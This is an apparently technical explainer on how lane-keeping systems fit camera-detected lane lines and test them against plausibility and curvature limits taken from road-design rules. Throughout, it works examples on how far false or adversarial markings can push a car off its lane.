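# Geometric plausibility checks and tracking filters for camera lane estimates

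## How a lane-keeping system uses road markings, and what a false marking changes

A lane-keeping system assists the driver by steering the car to hold it in its lane. Some versions act only when the car drifts towards a line, while automated lane centring steers continuously. In both, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, software finds the painted lines and computes where the lane runs, and a motor turns the steering to match. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that the share of US vehicles with lane keeping rose from 1.4% in model year 2015 to 86.3% in model year 2023.

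A lane-keeping system steers by its lane estimate, the position and shape it currently computes for the lane lines ahead. A false marking is something on the road that corrupts this estimate, either because the software mistakes it for a lane line or because it makes the software misplace a real one. Failing to detect a real line also makes the estimate less accurate. Engineers use two classical protections. A plausibility check rejects or discounts a lane estimate that is unlikely on a real road, such as a motorway lane two metres wide. Tracking follows a line across successive camera frames as one object, called a track, so that the software can compare each new detection with the line's position a moment earlier.

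ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the performance standard for lane keeping on highways, explicitly excludes sensor performance and lets the manufacturer decide whether the system must detect both lane lines or only one.

### From camera image to steering wheel

The best-documented chain belongs to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the version of that time step by step:

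1. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, and the software crops each one to the stretch of road that matters.
2. A neural network, a program trained on example images, outputs points along the left line, the right line and a predicted driving path. Each has 192 points at one-metre spacing, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence for every line.
3. A fitting step turns each set of points into a smooth curve, a cubic polynomial.
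4. The software computes a desired path. It averages the network's own path with the midline between the two fitted lines, and gives less weight to whatever has low confidence.
5. A controller works out the steering angle that best follows this path, given the car's speed and present steering.
6. The last stage sends the steering motor small changes of angle, 100 times a second, none larger than 0.25°.

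OpenPilot has since moved to a network trained end to end, but the older arrangement is still in use elsewhere. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a small research vehicle that uses the same sequence of points, polynomials and centre line. When one line leaves the picture, the vehicle estimates the centre from the other line and an assumed lane width, a fallback known as single-sided centring. *Multisensor Tracking of Lane Boundaries based on Smart Sensor Fusion*, by Camarda, Davoine and colleagues, reports that the ready-made cameras used in full-sized cars output a cubic polynomial for each line as standard.

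Plausibility checks and tracking usually sit between the fitted curves and the desired path. In the design of Camarda and colleagues, a newly detected line is a candidate until new measurements confirm it as a track. From then on, the software shifts each track to allow for the car's own movement, matches new curves to the existing tracks, and uses a Kalman filter to correct each track with its matching curve. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes similar processing in Tesla's 2018 production software, with a stage that filtered out false detections, a strict check on some parameters for the car's internal map, and a stored history of the lanes.

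In the 2020 version of OpenPilot, the network passed a set of internal features from each frame to the next. This steadies the output because lane lines rarely change much in the twentieth of a second between frames. It partly serves as a tracker, but it has no explicit threshold that an engineer could write down and test.

The checks are limited because they run after the system has reduced the image to a few numbers describing each curve. A false line with a believable position, direction and bend gives the same numbers as a real one.

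### Offset, heading, curvature and look-ahead

Four quantities describe nearly everything the checks examine. In a view of the road from above, the car is at the bottom of the page, pointing straight up, and a lane line runs up the page beside it.

The lateral offset is the sideways distance from the car to the lane line or to the lane centre. The heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's direction. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend of 1,000 m radius has a curvature of 0.001 per metre and a straight road has zero. The look-ahead distance is how far ahead of the car the controller reads the path before setting the steering.

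For gentle roads one formula ties the four together:

y(x) ≈ y₀ + ψx + ½κx²

Here y is the line's sideways position at look-ahead distance x, y₀ is the lateral offset beside the car, ψ is the heading error in radians and κ is the curvature. An error of 0.2 m in the lateral offset moves the line by 0.2 m at any look-ahead distance. At 30 m, a heading error of one degree moves it by 0.52 m, and a false curvature of 0.001 per metre moves it by 0.45 m. Doubling the look-ahead distance doubles the heading term and quadruples the curvature term, so small errors in the line's shape matter more than they appear to beside the car.

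With two lines, the car's distance from the lane centre is half the difference between its distances to the left and right lines. If those distances are 2.0 m and 1.6 m, the car is 0.2 m off centre. Their sum is the lane width, and a check on lane width relies on that sum staying nearly constant. It does in one drive plotted in *OpenLKA* by Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), who recorded these distances on 62 production car models over 389 hours.

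Averaging two lines also reduces the effect of an error in one of them. If the software places the left line a metre too far left and the right line correctly, the computed centre moves by half a metre. It would move by the full metre under single-sided centring from the left line.

### Four ways for the estimate to go wrong

**An added line** is a false line that appears beside the real ones. It can be accidental. When road crews remove old markings after a layout change, they often leave a faint trace. Motoring Research's *Why ‘ghost’ road markings pose a danger to self-driving cars* reports that Highways England put £685,000 into the problem. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other sources that researchers have exploited, including shadows, tyre marks and lines projected from a drone or a digital billboard. In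 these cases the true line is still visible, so the software still has a correct candidate to choose.

**A displaced or bent line** is a real line that the software puts in the wrong place or gives the wrong shape. Sato and colleagues' road patches left the painted lines unchanged, but the detected lane curved off to one side. This kind of error adds no extra line that would raise suspicion, and if both lines bend together, the detected lane keeps its width.

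**A hidden line** is real paint that the software does not detect because the paint is covered, disguised or worn away. The most common causes are everyday ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, describe a car on pale pavement with white markings that drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, with a large truck alongside, before the driver took over.

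The driver may get no warning of this. Yang and colleagues compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering, over 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models. They estimate that the dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. They had no true label for each second, so they inferred this figure from a statistical model of how the three imperfect signals agree. When the dashboard showed a detected lane but the separate camera had low confidence, and the driver was not in control, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the dashboard and camera agreed.

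A false line can be placed in a gap where the road has no marking. Junctions, ramps and turn lanes all have such gaps, and cars handle them poorly even without interference. MnDOT's *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) found that ramps and turn lanes without a dotted extension of the line often caused unintended lane shifts. Tencent Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road in an intersection, and the 2018 Tesla software treated them as a continuation of the lane the car had just left and steered towards the oncoming side. This is the worst case for a plausibility check because there is no true line to compare with the false one.

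The same laboratory also managed to hide a line, but only with patches so conspicuous that it expected a driver to notice them. It suspected that hiding was hard because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and covered lines. A test of one car with one software version cannot show whether adding a line is generally easier than hiding one. But the suggested reason would apply widely, because a network that has learned to complete a worn line from fragments may also detect a line in marks that were never part of one.

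A wrong lane estimate does not always take a car out of its lane, and cars sometimes leave the lane even when the estimate is correct. Wang and colleagues sort failures on the road into perception, planning and control. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide in a sharp bend, which they attribute to steering limits. A Ford Mach-E stayed central where the road divided, and they guess that its planning software followed the line that had not changed.

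### A car at 100 km/h, and the mark of failure

A single example makes the checks easier to compare. A car travels at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) in a lane 3.6 m wide, and its camera supplies 20 lane estimates a second, or one every 1.39 m. The system fails if an error carries the car 0.735 m from the lane centre within 2.5 s, which is 50 estimates and about 70 m of road.

Both limits come from Sato and colleagues. The distance is the gap between the side of a centred car and the lane line:

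(L − C) / 2 = (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m

L is the lane width and C is the width of the car, in this case a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors. On a local road with 2.7 m lanes, the same car has only 0.285 m on each side. Because C includes the mirrors, the tyres are still inside the lane when the car has drifted 0.735 m, so that distance means the start of a departure and not yet a collision. Wang and colleagues used a similar threshold of 0.65 m for critical failures when they analysed production cars, and found that the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the centre under good conditions.

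The 2.5 s is the time allowed for the driver to step in. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which governs approval of systems that assist with steering and speed together, keeps the driver responsible and requires constant supervision, so a fair test has to give an attentive driver time to respond. Sato and colleagues took the figure from California's commercial driver handbook, which allows 1.75 s to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 s to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 s.

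These times are for braking, and the paper has to argue that taking back a steering wheel the driver isn't actively turning is comparable. Real drivers may well be slower. In a simulator study the paper cites, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 s after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. A short time limit is cautious for showing that an attack works but lenient for judging a defence, because an error that needs four seconds to push the car out of its lane counts as a pass.

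A small heading angle or a gentle sideways acceleration is enough for a car to reach the mark. A car that holds a heading 0.6° away from the lane's direction drifts 0.735 m in 2.5 s. A car that starts parallel to the lane needs a steady sideways acceleration of 0.24 m/s² to drift as far in the same time, which is less than a tenth of the 3 m/s² that ISO allows a lane-keeping system to produce.

### Why one bad frame hardly matters

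If the lane estimate is badly wrong in one frame and the controller commands 90° of steering, the motor can add only 0.25° every hundredth of a second, or 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that this moves a car traveling at 45 mph (20 m/s) sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

A rough calculation supports the 0.3 mm figure. If 15° at the steering wheel turns the front wheels by 1° and the axles are 2.7 m apart, 1.25° at the steering wheel gives a sideways acceleration of about 0.22 m/s², which moves the car 0.27 mm in 0.05 s. At 100 km/h, the car moves about 0.5 mm. The frame also leaves the car pointing very slightly the wrong way. The 0.3 mm does not include the resulting drift, but even at 100 km/h this is only about 2 cm per second until later frames correct it.

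This is one reason to be wary of results from testing a detector on its own. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated a detector more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete vehicle when tracking, planning and control were running.

The protection fades quickly if the error lasts, because each frame adds to the steering angle left by the previous one. The ISO standard caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s² and recommends that it build up at no more than 5 m/s³. A system within both limits can still move the car 0.735 m in just under one second, close to the 0.97 s that Sato and colleagues measured in a highway simulation. An error that moves the car this fast must therefore last for about 20 consecutive estimates, which gives a frame-to-frame comparison about 20 chances to detect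 it. A more gradual error can be spread over all 50 estimates, so that the false lane shifts sideways by an average of only 15 mm from one estimate to the next.

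## Fitting a lane with a polynomial or a clothoid

Engineers fit a curve to the detected points of each lane line to remove noise and give the controller a smooth path. The fit is also the first plausibility check, because the curve can only take shapes that its designer expected a road to have.

### The clothoid and its cubic approximation

Road designers avoid sudden changes of curvature, because a driver would have to jerk the wheel to follow them. A typical rural bend, according to Schindler, Maier and Janda (2012), in *Generation of High Precision Digital Maps using Circular Arc Splines*, consists of a straight, a clothoid, a circular arc, a second clothoid and another straight. A clothoid is a curve whose curvature changes linearly with the distance l along it:

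c(l) = c₀ + c₁·l

Here c₀ is the curvature at the start, in 1/m, and c₁ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the curve, in 1/m². If both are zero, the curve is a straight line, and if only c₁ is zero, it is a circular arc. A car moving at constant speed follows a clothoid when the driver turns the steering wheel at a steady rate.

Curvature is the change of heading per metre, so integrating it along the curve gives the heading φ:

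φ(l) = θ + c₀l + ½c₁l²

θ is the heading at the start. (The formula in the previous section had ψ for this angle and κ for c₀.) A short step dl along the curve moves a point forward by cos φ·dl and sideways by sin φ·dl, and integrating again gives the position:

x(l) = ∫ cos φ dl,  y(l) = y₀ + ∫ sin φ dl

These integrals have no closed solution. On a gentle road, though, φ is small, so cos φ is close to 1 and sin φ is close to φ. Distance along the curve is then nearly the same as distance ahead, and the second integral becomes a cubic polynomial:

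y(x) ≈ y₀ + θx + c₀x²/2 + c₁x³/6

The first three terms are the offset, heading and curvature terms of the earlier formula. The new fourth term, a cubic term for changing curvature, matters mainly at a distance. If a road goes from straight to a 1,000 m radius over 100 m, c₁ is 0.00001 per square metre, and this term moves the line by 0.11 m at 40 m and by 0.57 m at 70 m.

*Fusion of Clothoid Segments for a More Accurate and Updated Prediction* (Gackstatter, Heinemann and colleagues) treats the approximation as valid as long as the heading changes by less than 15°. *Long-range road geometry estimation using moving vehicles and road-side observations* (Hammarstrand, Fatemi and colleagues) cites the same limit and adds a range limit of about 60 m. A bend of 230 m radius reaches both limits at the same point, where the polynomial is about 13 cm away from the true arc. On a bend of 1,000 m radius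 the error at 60 m is under 2 mm, so on a motorway the approximation adds almost no error at the distances a camera can see well.

This description of the road is about as old as driving by camera. Dickmanns and Zapp (1987), in *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*, found that computing the curvature explicitly removed a constant steering error that their earlier system had made in bends. Dickmanns's web page *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance* lists the description of road shape and frame-to-frame updating of the estimate, which a later section covers, as the two keys to a 1987 run at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn. The two work well together because the curvature beside a car moving at speed V changes by c₁V every second, so the parameters that describe the road also predict how it will look in the next frame.

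Dickmanns and Mysliwetz (1992) extended the method to hills in *Recursive 3-D road and relative ego-state recognition*. Their van estimated nine road and vehicle parameters 25 times a second on a country road, using five 1980s Intel processors. Clothoids also worked on dirt tracks that were not designed with them, according to *A.3.3 Various types of roads*, another page of the same website.

### Stiff curves and flexible ones

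A quadratic has constant curvature in this approximation, so it can describe a straight lane or a steady bend. A cubic can also describe a bend that tightens, relaxes or reverses direction once. Cubics remain common. *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), for example, uses one for each lane boundary.

Khosla (2004) warns in the patent *Method and apparatus for estimation of forward path geometry of a vehicle* that a higher-order polynomial would follow measurement noise. The small research vehicle in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* fits a quadratic only when it has more than 16 points on a lane marking. With 6 to 16 points, it fits a straight line, because a quadratic would bend to match noise when the marking is short or partly covered.

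The same problem affects neural networks that output the coefficients directly. *GFSR* (2026) notes that a small error in a coefficient can grow along the curve until the line is far from where it should be. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) attributes unpredictable distortions to high-order coefficients in particular.

A spline divides the line into low-order polynomial pieces and joins them smoothly, with a few control points setting the shape. In the common B-spline, these points generally lie off the curve. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) instead uses a Catmull-Rom spline, which passes through its control points, so each one is a position on the lane line. The pieces can be as short as the designer likes. For map data, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*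 (2024) keeps halving a lane segment until a cubic fits it to within 0.1 m. Huang and Teller's *Probabilistic Lane Estimation using Basis Curves* joins short straight segments, which lets it follow complicated roads without assuming that the car starts out aligned with a lane.

A chain of clothoids has the same flexibility and keeps the link to road design, but it is less convenient to compute with. Schindler and colleagues point out that finding the distance from a point to a clothoid takes an iterative search, and that a line parallel to a clothoid is generally not a clothoid. The left and right edges of a real lane therefore can't both match the model exactly. Schindler and colleagues built their maps from circular arcs, which have neither problem, and accepted jumps in curvature between arcs.

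### Least squares on eight points

Suppose the camera finds eight points on a straight lane line, one every 5 m from 5 to 40 m ahead, and the car is parallel to the line. The five nearest points are correct, but the three farthest are 0.3 m too far left. If y is measured from the true line, the correct points have y = 0 and the other three have y = 0.3 m, so any offset, heading or curvature in the fitted curve is an error.

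Least-squares fitting of a quadratic works as follows:

1. For any trial values of y₀, θ and c₀, compute the residual of each point, meaning its sideways distance from the trial curve.
2. Square the residuals and add them up.
3. Find the values that make this sum as small as possible. At the minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives three linear equations.
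4. Solve the equations.

With a = y₀, b = θ and c = c₀/2, the equations for these eight points are:

8a + 180b + 5,100c = 0.9

180a + 5,100b + 162,000c = 31.5

5,100a + 162,000b + 5,482,500c = 1,117.5

The numbers on the left are sums of powers of the distances, and those on the right are the same sums weighted by the sideways positions. Far points therefore strongly affect the curvature. In the last equation, the point at 40 m has 64 times the weight of the point at 5 m. The solution is an offset of 5 mm, a heading of −0.0054 radians (−0.31°) and a curvature of 0.00071 per metre, or a radius of 1,400 m. The software has fitted a gentle bend to the left to a straight line with a sideways step.

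The table compares this result with other fits to the same points. Positive values are to the left.

| Fit | Offset beside the car | Heading | Curvature beside the car | Error at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all points | −0.13 m | +0.61° | 0 by definition | 0.19 m |
| Quadratic, all points | +0.01 m | −0.31° | 0.0007 (radius 1,400 m) | 0.17 m |
| Cubic, all points | +0.19 m | −2.54° | 0.0048 (radius 208 m) | 0.21 m |
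| Quadratic, outliers removed at 0.1 m tolerance | +0.06 m | −0.70° | 0.0010 (radius 1,040 m) | 0.13 m |
| Quadratic, outliers removed at 0.01 m tolerance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cubic and the quadratic stay within about 4 cm of each other between 5 and 40 m, yet the cubic's curvature beside the car is nearly seven times as large. The choice between them would barely affect a controller that reads the path 30 m ahead, but it would greatly change the behavior of one that steers by the curvature coefficient. At 100 km/h, even the quadratic's curvature corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 0.55 m/s². If the same error recurs in every frame, that is more than twice the acceleration needed to take the example car to the 0.735 m mark in 2.5 s.

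Weighting can reduce the leverage of the far points. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, Elster and Henrysson (2026) fit a clothoid to the path of another vehicle and divide each residual by the expected uncertainty of its point. This helps if the wrong points are also the uncertain ones, but a crisp false marking may produce points with low uncertainty.

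### Discarding the points that disagree

Robust fitting tries to find the wrong points and ignore them. The best-known method is RANSAC (random sample consensus). For a quadratic, it picks three points at random, draws the curve through them, and counts how many of the eight points lie within a chosen tolerance. After many draws, it takes the curve with the most points within tolerance and refits it to those points by least squares. Schindler and colleagues used RANSAC to clean up road-marking points before building their maps, and found that it removed most of the outliers.

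Eight points give 56 sets of three, of which 10 contain only correct points. A random draw has an 18% chance of picking one of these 10, and 24 draws give a 99% chance of picking at least one. With so few points, a computer can try all 56 sets.

With a tolerance of 1 cm, RANSAC recovers the straight line exactly in this example. The line has five inliers, no other curve has more than four, and the refit returns zero for all three coefficients.

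With a tolerance of 10 cm, it fails. A curve through the points at 5, 10 and 40 m bends gently enough to pass within 9 cm of seven of the eight points. The true line has only five points within tolerance, so the method selects the curve and discards only the point at 30 m. The refitted curve is somewhat closer to the true line at 30 m than the ordinary fit, but it bends more sharply.

The looser tolerance is more realistic. Schindler and colleagues allowed their map curves an error of 0.1 to 0.2 m because errors in the recorded points ruled out anything tighter, even though their survey vehicle's position was known to about 2 cm. The quadratic fit rejects all three false points on votes alone only if the tolerance is below 2 cm. At 10 cm, a bent curve could get more votes than the true line unless the false points were more than 0.8 m from that line.

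A less flexible model does better. If RANSAC fits only straight lines, any tolerance below 5 cm is enough, but it would then reject good points on a real bend.

Another approach keeps every point but replaces the squared residual with a loss that grows more slowly, so points far from the curve affect the fit less. The simplest such loss is the absolute residual. In the example, the true line has a total absolute error of 0.90 m and a curve through the points at 5, 15 and 40 m has 0.37 m, so the bend also fits better under this loss.

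If most of the points come from a false marking, all these robust methods will fit that marking, discard the real line, and return a fit that looks good. One remedy is to look for several curves at once. *Multi-instance robust fitting for non-classical geometric models* (2026) recovers two road curves from synthetic data in which an earlier method found only one. The software would still have to decide which curve was the lane.

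### What the form excludes and what it absorbs

A fitted quadratic or cubic can't contain a step, where the line jumps sideways, or a kink, where its direction changes at a single point. It also can't bend left, right and left again, because its curvature changes sign at most once. If a false marking has one of these shapes, the lane estimate won't reproduce it.

The marking may still influence the estimate, as the example shows. The fit turned a step in the points into a bend, and the step cannot be detected from the coefficients. The evidence is in the residuals, which software has to check before it discards the points. For the quadratic, the root-mean-square residual is 6.6 cm and the largest is 13 cm. Residuals of this size would be easy to distinguish from noise of 1 cm but hard to distinguish from noise of 10 cm. Deleting the point with the largest residual is not safe, because in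 the cubic fit that point is the one at 25 m, which is correct.

A smooth bend leaves no residual. A false line that starts out along the true one and curves away with a radius of 3.3 km is 0.24 m to the side at 40 m and 0.735 m at 70 m, so a car that follows it reaches the failure mark in 2.5 s. All eight points lie on a quadratic, and RANSAC keeps every one of them. Sato and colleagues' road patches produced an error of this general kind. The choice of formula gives no protection against such an error, and only a limit on the size of the coefficients could help.

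### The dispute over the single clothoid

Researchers have made two separate objections to describing the road ahead by one clothoid. They call for different remedies.

One problem with fitting a single clothoid or cubic is that real roads don't keep that shape for long enough. Khosla argued that curvature often begins to change abruptly, even on freeways where a straight leads into a curve, and that a single clothoid then misses the road on both sides of the change. In *Bayesian Road Estimation Using Onboard Sensors*, García-Fernández, Hammarstrand and colleagues gave the example of a straight road with a sharp curve at long range, which a cubic can't follow however good the measurements are.

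The other concerns the coefficients. Schwartz (2003), in *Clothoid road geometry unsuitable for sensor fusion clothoid parameter sloshing*, showed that small measurement errors can produce very different clothoid parameters while leaving the shape of the lane almost unchanged. Schwartz calls this "sloshing", because one coefficient rises while another falls to compensate. The quadratic and cubic fits in the table show the same effect. Schwartz's objection was to using clothoids in sensor fusion, where a system combines coefficients from a camera, a radar and a map. The paper's abstract contains no objection about the shape of roads.

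Gackstatter and colleagues replied that averaging coefficients works well if all of them are averaged together and the segments have similar lengths. They repeated Schwartz's example 1,000 times with simulated noise and found no problem. But in their own illustration of sloshing, two clothoids with starting radii of 1,000 m and 250 m look alike over 50 m yet are roughly half a metre apart about halfway along, which is less reassuring for lane keeping. Hammarstrand and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating four positions along each of the camera's polynomials and giving those to the filter as measurements, instead of combining coefficients.

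The usual answer to the objection about shape is to use more segments. Khosla's patent joins two clothoids at a fixed distance, for example 50 m ahead for a sensor with a 100 m range, because noise makes the true transition hard to find. In a simulation with eight points spaced 10 m apart, the two-clothoid model had smaller errors than a single clothoid, especially near the transitions. García-Fernández and colleagues dropped the clothoid and stored the curvature at closely spaced points, assuming that neighbouring values are similar.

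Hammarstrand and colleagues then returned to clothoids, using five 50 m segments. Position, heading and curvature must match at every join, so each segment adds only one free parameter, its own c₁. They compared two ways of computing a chain of two 100 m segments on simulated winding highways. With the cubic formula, errors passed from one segment to the next and the model could not describe the road out to 200 m. A more accurate approximation kept the error to about 1 cm.

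Elster and Henrysson adopted this chain in 2026 and used map data to help set the segment lengths, with shorter segments where the road bends more. They tested it on a highway and on snow-covered country roads. Adding map data and the paths of other vehicles improved the estimates, mostly at long range. They measured error against a centre line reconstructed from the vehicle's own sensor data, including the same lane markings, so their figures reflect consistency more than accuracy. Their model also leaves out exits and forks, where lane-keeping systems often go wrong.

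The objection about shape matters less for camera-based lane keeping than the literature might suggest. Suppose a road runs straight for 20 m and then enters a bend of 300 m radius with no transition. A single cubic fitted to eight correct points between 5 and 40 m stays within about 1 cm of all of them. Extra segments are useful at 100 or 200 m, where a system must determine whether a vehicle ahead is in its own lane. Segments short enough to fall within the first 40 m would also let the estimate follow false shapes that a single cubic smooths out.

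Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025), in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, also object that a single-clothoid fit places no bounds on curvature, whatever the range. They fit a curvature model that is bounded by construction, and they assume that the sharpest possible bend is known in advance.

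## Limits on curvature taken from road-design rules

A fit with bounded curvature, such as Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger's, needs a value for the sharpest bend the car might meet. For each design speed, the speed a road is laid out for, road engineers' manuals give a minimum radius and limit how abruptly a bend may begin.

### The minimum radius

A car in a bend of radius R accelerates towards the inside at v²/R, where v is its speed in m/s. Friction on the tyres supplies part of the force. Gravity supplies the rest if the road is banked, with its outer edge higher than its inner edge. For small angles the balance is:

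v²/R = g(e + f)

Here g is 9.81 m/s², e is the banking (0.06 means a rise of 6 cm per metre of road width) and f is the side-friction factor, the sideways tyre force divided by the car's weight. Solving for R, with the speed V in km/h, gives the minimum-radius rule:

R = V²/(127(e + f))

The constant 127 is 9.81 × 3.6², which combines gravitational acceleration in m/s² with the conversion from km/h to m/s. A designer finds the minimum radius by using the largest e and f that the manual permits. AASHTO, the association of US state highway departments, called the result "a limiting value of curvature for a given design speed" in its 1994 policy, which the University of Idaho's *Minimum Radius* reprints.

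The permitted f is well below what tyres can deliver. German designers normally use no more than half of the sideways grip available on a wet road, according to *Bemessungsgrundlagen im Straßenwesen* (2013), lecture notes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In the US the criterion is comfort. *Horizontal Alignment*, a federal guide, explains that the combination of banking, friction and radius should be acceptable to most drivers. The permitted f also falls with speed. AASHTO's 2018 values, as Iowa DOT reproduces them, are 0.16 at 40 mph (64 km/h), 0.12 at 60 mph (97 km/h) and 0.08 at 80 mph (129 km/h).

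For the example car at 100 km/h, e = 0.06 and f = 0.12 give a radius of 437 m. BC MoTI (2019), the transport ministry of British Columbia, lists 440 m for the same speed and banking in its supplement to the Canadian design guide. Other authorities are close to this:

- TxDOT's *Superelevation Rate on Rural and High-Speed Suburban, Urban, and Urban Core Facilities* gives 1,500 ft (457 m) at 60 mph, with banking of at most 4%.
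- The German motorway guideline, RAA, sets 470 m for motorway-like roads with a design speed of 100 km/h, as reported by Holzwarth (2022), in *Frequency and Safety of Small Radii on Motorway-like Roads in Greater Stuttgart*.
- The German rural-road guideline, RAL, recommends 400 to 900 m at 100 km/h, 300 to 600 m at 90 km/h and 200 to 400 m at 70 km/h. The upper figures are there so that a minor road doesn't look like a fast one and tempt drivers to overtake.

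### How abruptly a bend may begin

Designers describe the clothoid that leads from a straight into an arc of radius R by a parameter A, in metres:

A² = R·L

The curvature rises by 1/R over the clothoid's length L, so its rate of change is c₁ = 1/(R·L) = 1/A². A small A makes the curve start abruptly.

The German rule limits the clothoid parameter A to R/3 ≤ A ≤ R, where R is the bend's radius. KIT explains that drivers can't see a clothoid that is too short, while one that is too long hides the arc that follows. At A = R/3, the clothoid is R/9 long and turns the road by 3.2°, about the smallest change of direction the rule's makers expected a driver to notice. For a 437 m bend, the minimum A is 146 m, which gives a clothoid 49 m long.

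The usual US formula starts from the passengers' comfort. As University of Idaho teaching material gives it, the shortest clothoid is

L = 3.15v³/(RC)

with v in mph and lengths in feet. C is the rate at which the sideways acceleration may build up, usually 1 to 3 ft/s³ (0.30 to 0.91 m/s³). In metric units the factor 3.15 disappears, and since c₁ = 1/(R·L), the formula becomes

c₁ = C/v³

This limit is convenient for a plausibility check because it doesn't depend on the radius of the arc, which the camera may not yet see when the clothoid starts. A check based on the German limit, A = R/3, has to assume the sharpest bend allowed at that speed, which gives c₁ = 9/R² with R at its minimum.

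Some real bends start without a clothoid. German designers may leave it out if the radius is over 1,000 m or if the whole bend turns by less than 9°. In the US, clothoids are optional. NCHRP, the US highway research programme, suggested considering one only where the sideways acceleration exceeds 1.3 m/s², which at 100 km/h means a radius below 594 m. TxDOT's *Horizontal Alignment* rules also allow a road designed for 50 mph or more to change direction by up to half a degree without a curve.

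### From design rule to plausibility check

With these two rules, a check on each fitted lane line takes four steps:

1. Read the car's speed and look up the minimum radius R.
2. Compare the curvature beside the car, c₀, with the limit 1/R, ignoring its sign.
3. Do the same with the curvature at the far end of the visible line, c₀ + c₁x. A curve can pass beside the car and still be too sharp 40 m ahead.
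4. Compare c₁ with its own limit, either 9/R² or C/v³.

Road engineers run almost the same test on their designs. IHSDM, a US program for reviewing road designs, rearranges the rule to compute the highest speed that suits each curve, √(127R(e + f)). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines this as the "inferred design speed" and notes that calculating it takes a few iterations because f depends on speed.

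The table gives the limits for several speeds. The radii come from BC MoTI and are for 6% banking, and the limit on c₁ comes from applying the German rule A = R/3 to them. The last two columns give the time a car on a straight road would take to move 0.735 m sideways if it followed a false bend at the limit.

| Speed | Minimum radius | Limit on c₀ (1/m) | Limit on c₁ (1/m²) | Time to 0.735 m, arc only | Time to 0.735 m, clothoid first |
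|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 55 m | 0.018 | 0.0030 | 0.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 60 km/h | 130 m | 0.0077 | 0.00053 | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 80 km/h | 250 m | 0.0040 | 0.00014 | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 440 m | 0.0023 | 0.000046 | 0.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 120 km/h | 750 m | 0.0013 | 0.000016 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |

The limit on curvature falls by a factor of 14 between 40 and 120 km/h, but the time for a sudden arc hardly changes. That time depends only on the sideways acceleration, which the design rules keep within a fairly narrow range, from 2.2 m/s² at 40 km/h to 1.5 m/s² at 120 km/h.

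At 100 km/h, the curvature limit rejects the cubic fit to the eight points in the previous section, because its radius of 208 m beside the car would suit a road for about 73 km/h. The quadratic's false bend, with a radius of 1,400 m, passes easily. So does the 1,040 m bend that remained after RANSAC with the looser tolerance.

### A false bend at 100 km/h

Suppose the road is straight but the lane estimate shows a bend of 437 m radius, exactly at the limit. Suppose also that the car's centre stays on this false centre line at a constant 27.8 m/s.

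If the false bend is a circular arc, the sideways error after x metres is x²/(2R). It reaches 0.735 m at x = √(2 × 437 × 0.735) = 25.4 m, or after 0.91 s. After 2.5 s it is 5.5 m, well into the next lane or off the road.

If the false bend begins as a legal clothoid with A = R/3, the error grows as c₁x³/6, with c₁ = 1/146² = 0.000047 per square metre. It reaches 0.735 m after 45.4 m and 1.64 s, while the car is still on the clothoid. At the end of the clothoid, the error is 0.90 m and the car points 3.2° away from the road. The remaining 21 m of arc add 1.65 m, so the error after 2.5 s is about 2.6 m.

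Other legal ways into a bend give different times, all for the same car and a straight road:

| False bend | Time to 0.735 m | Error after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 437 m arc, no clothoid | 0.91 s | 5.5 m |
| 1,000 m arc, no clothoid | 1.38 s | 2.4 m |
| 437 m arc after a clothoid with A = R/3 | 1.64 s | 2.6 m |
| 437 m arc after a clothoid with C = 3 ft/s³ | 1.69 s | 2.4 m |
| 440 m arc after an 80 m clothoid (BC MoTI's minimum for two lanes) | 1.93 s | 1.6 m |
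| Clothoid with C = 1 ft/s³ | 2.44 s | 0.79 m |

The 1,000 m arc is less than half as sharp as the 437 m bend, but it reaches the mark sooner than the sharper bend with its clothoid. German rules allow a slightly gentler arc without a clothoid, so a check that accepts all legal roads has to accept a similar jump in curvature, which removes part of the benefit of the limit on c₁. The exemption for bends that turn by less than 9° is a bigger problem because it can cover even a 437 m radius. A 60 m arc of that radius turns by 7.9° and meets the German minimum length for that class of road. RAL normally requires a radius of more than 450 m after a long straight, but a 450 m radius only increases the time to reach the mark from 0.91 to 0.93 s.

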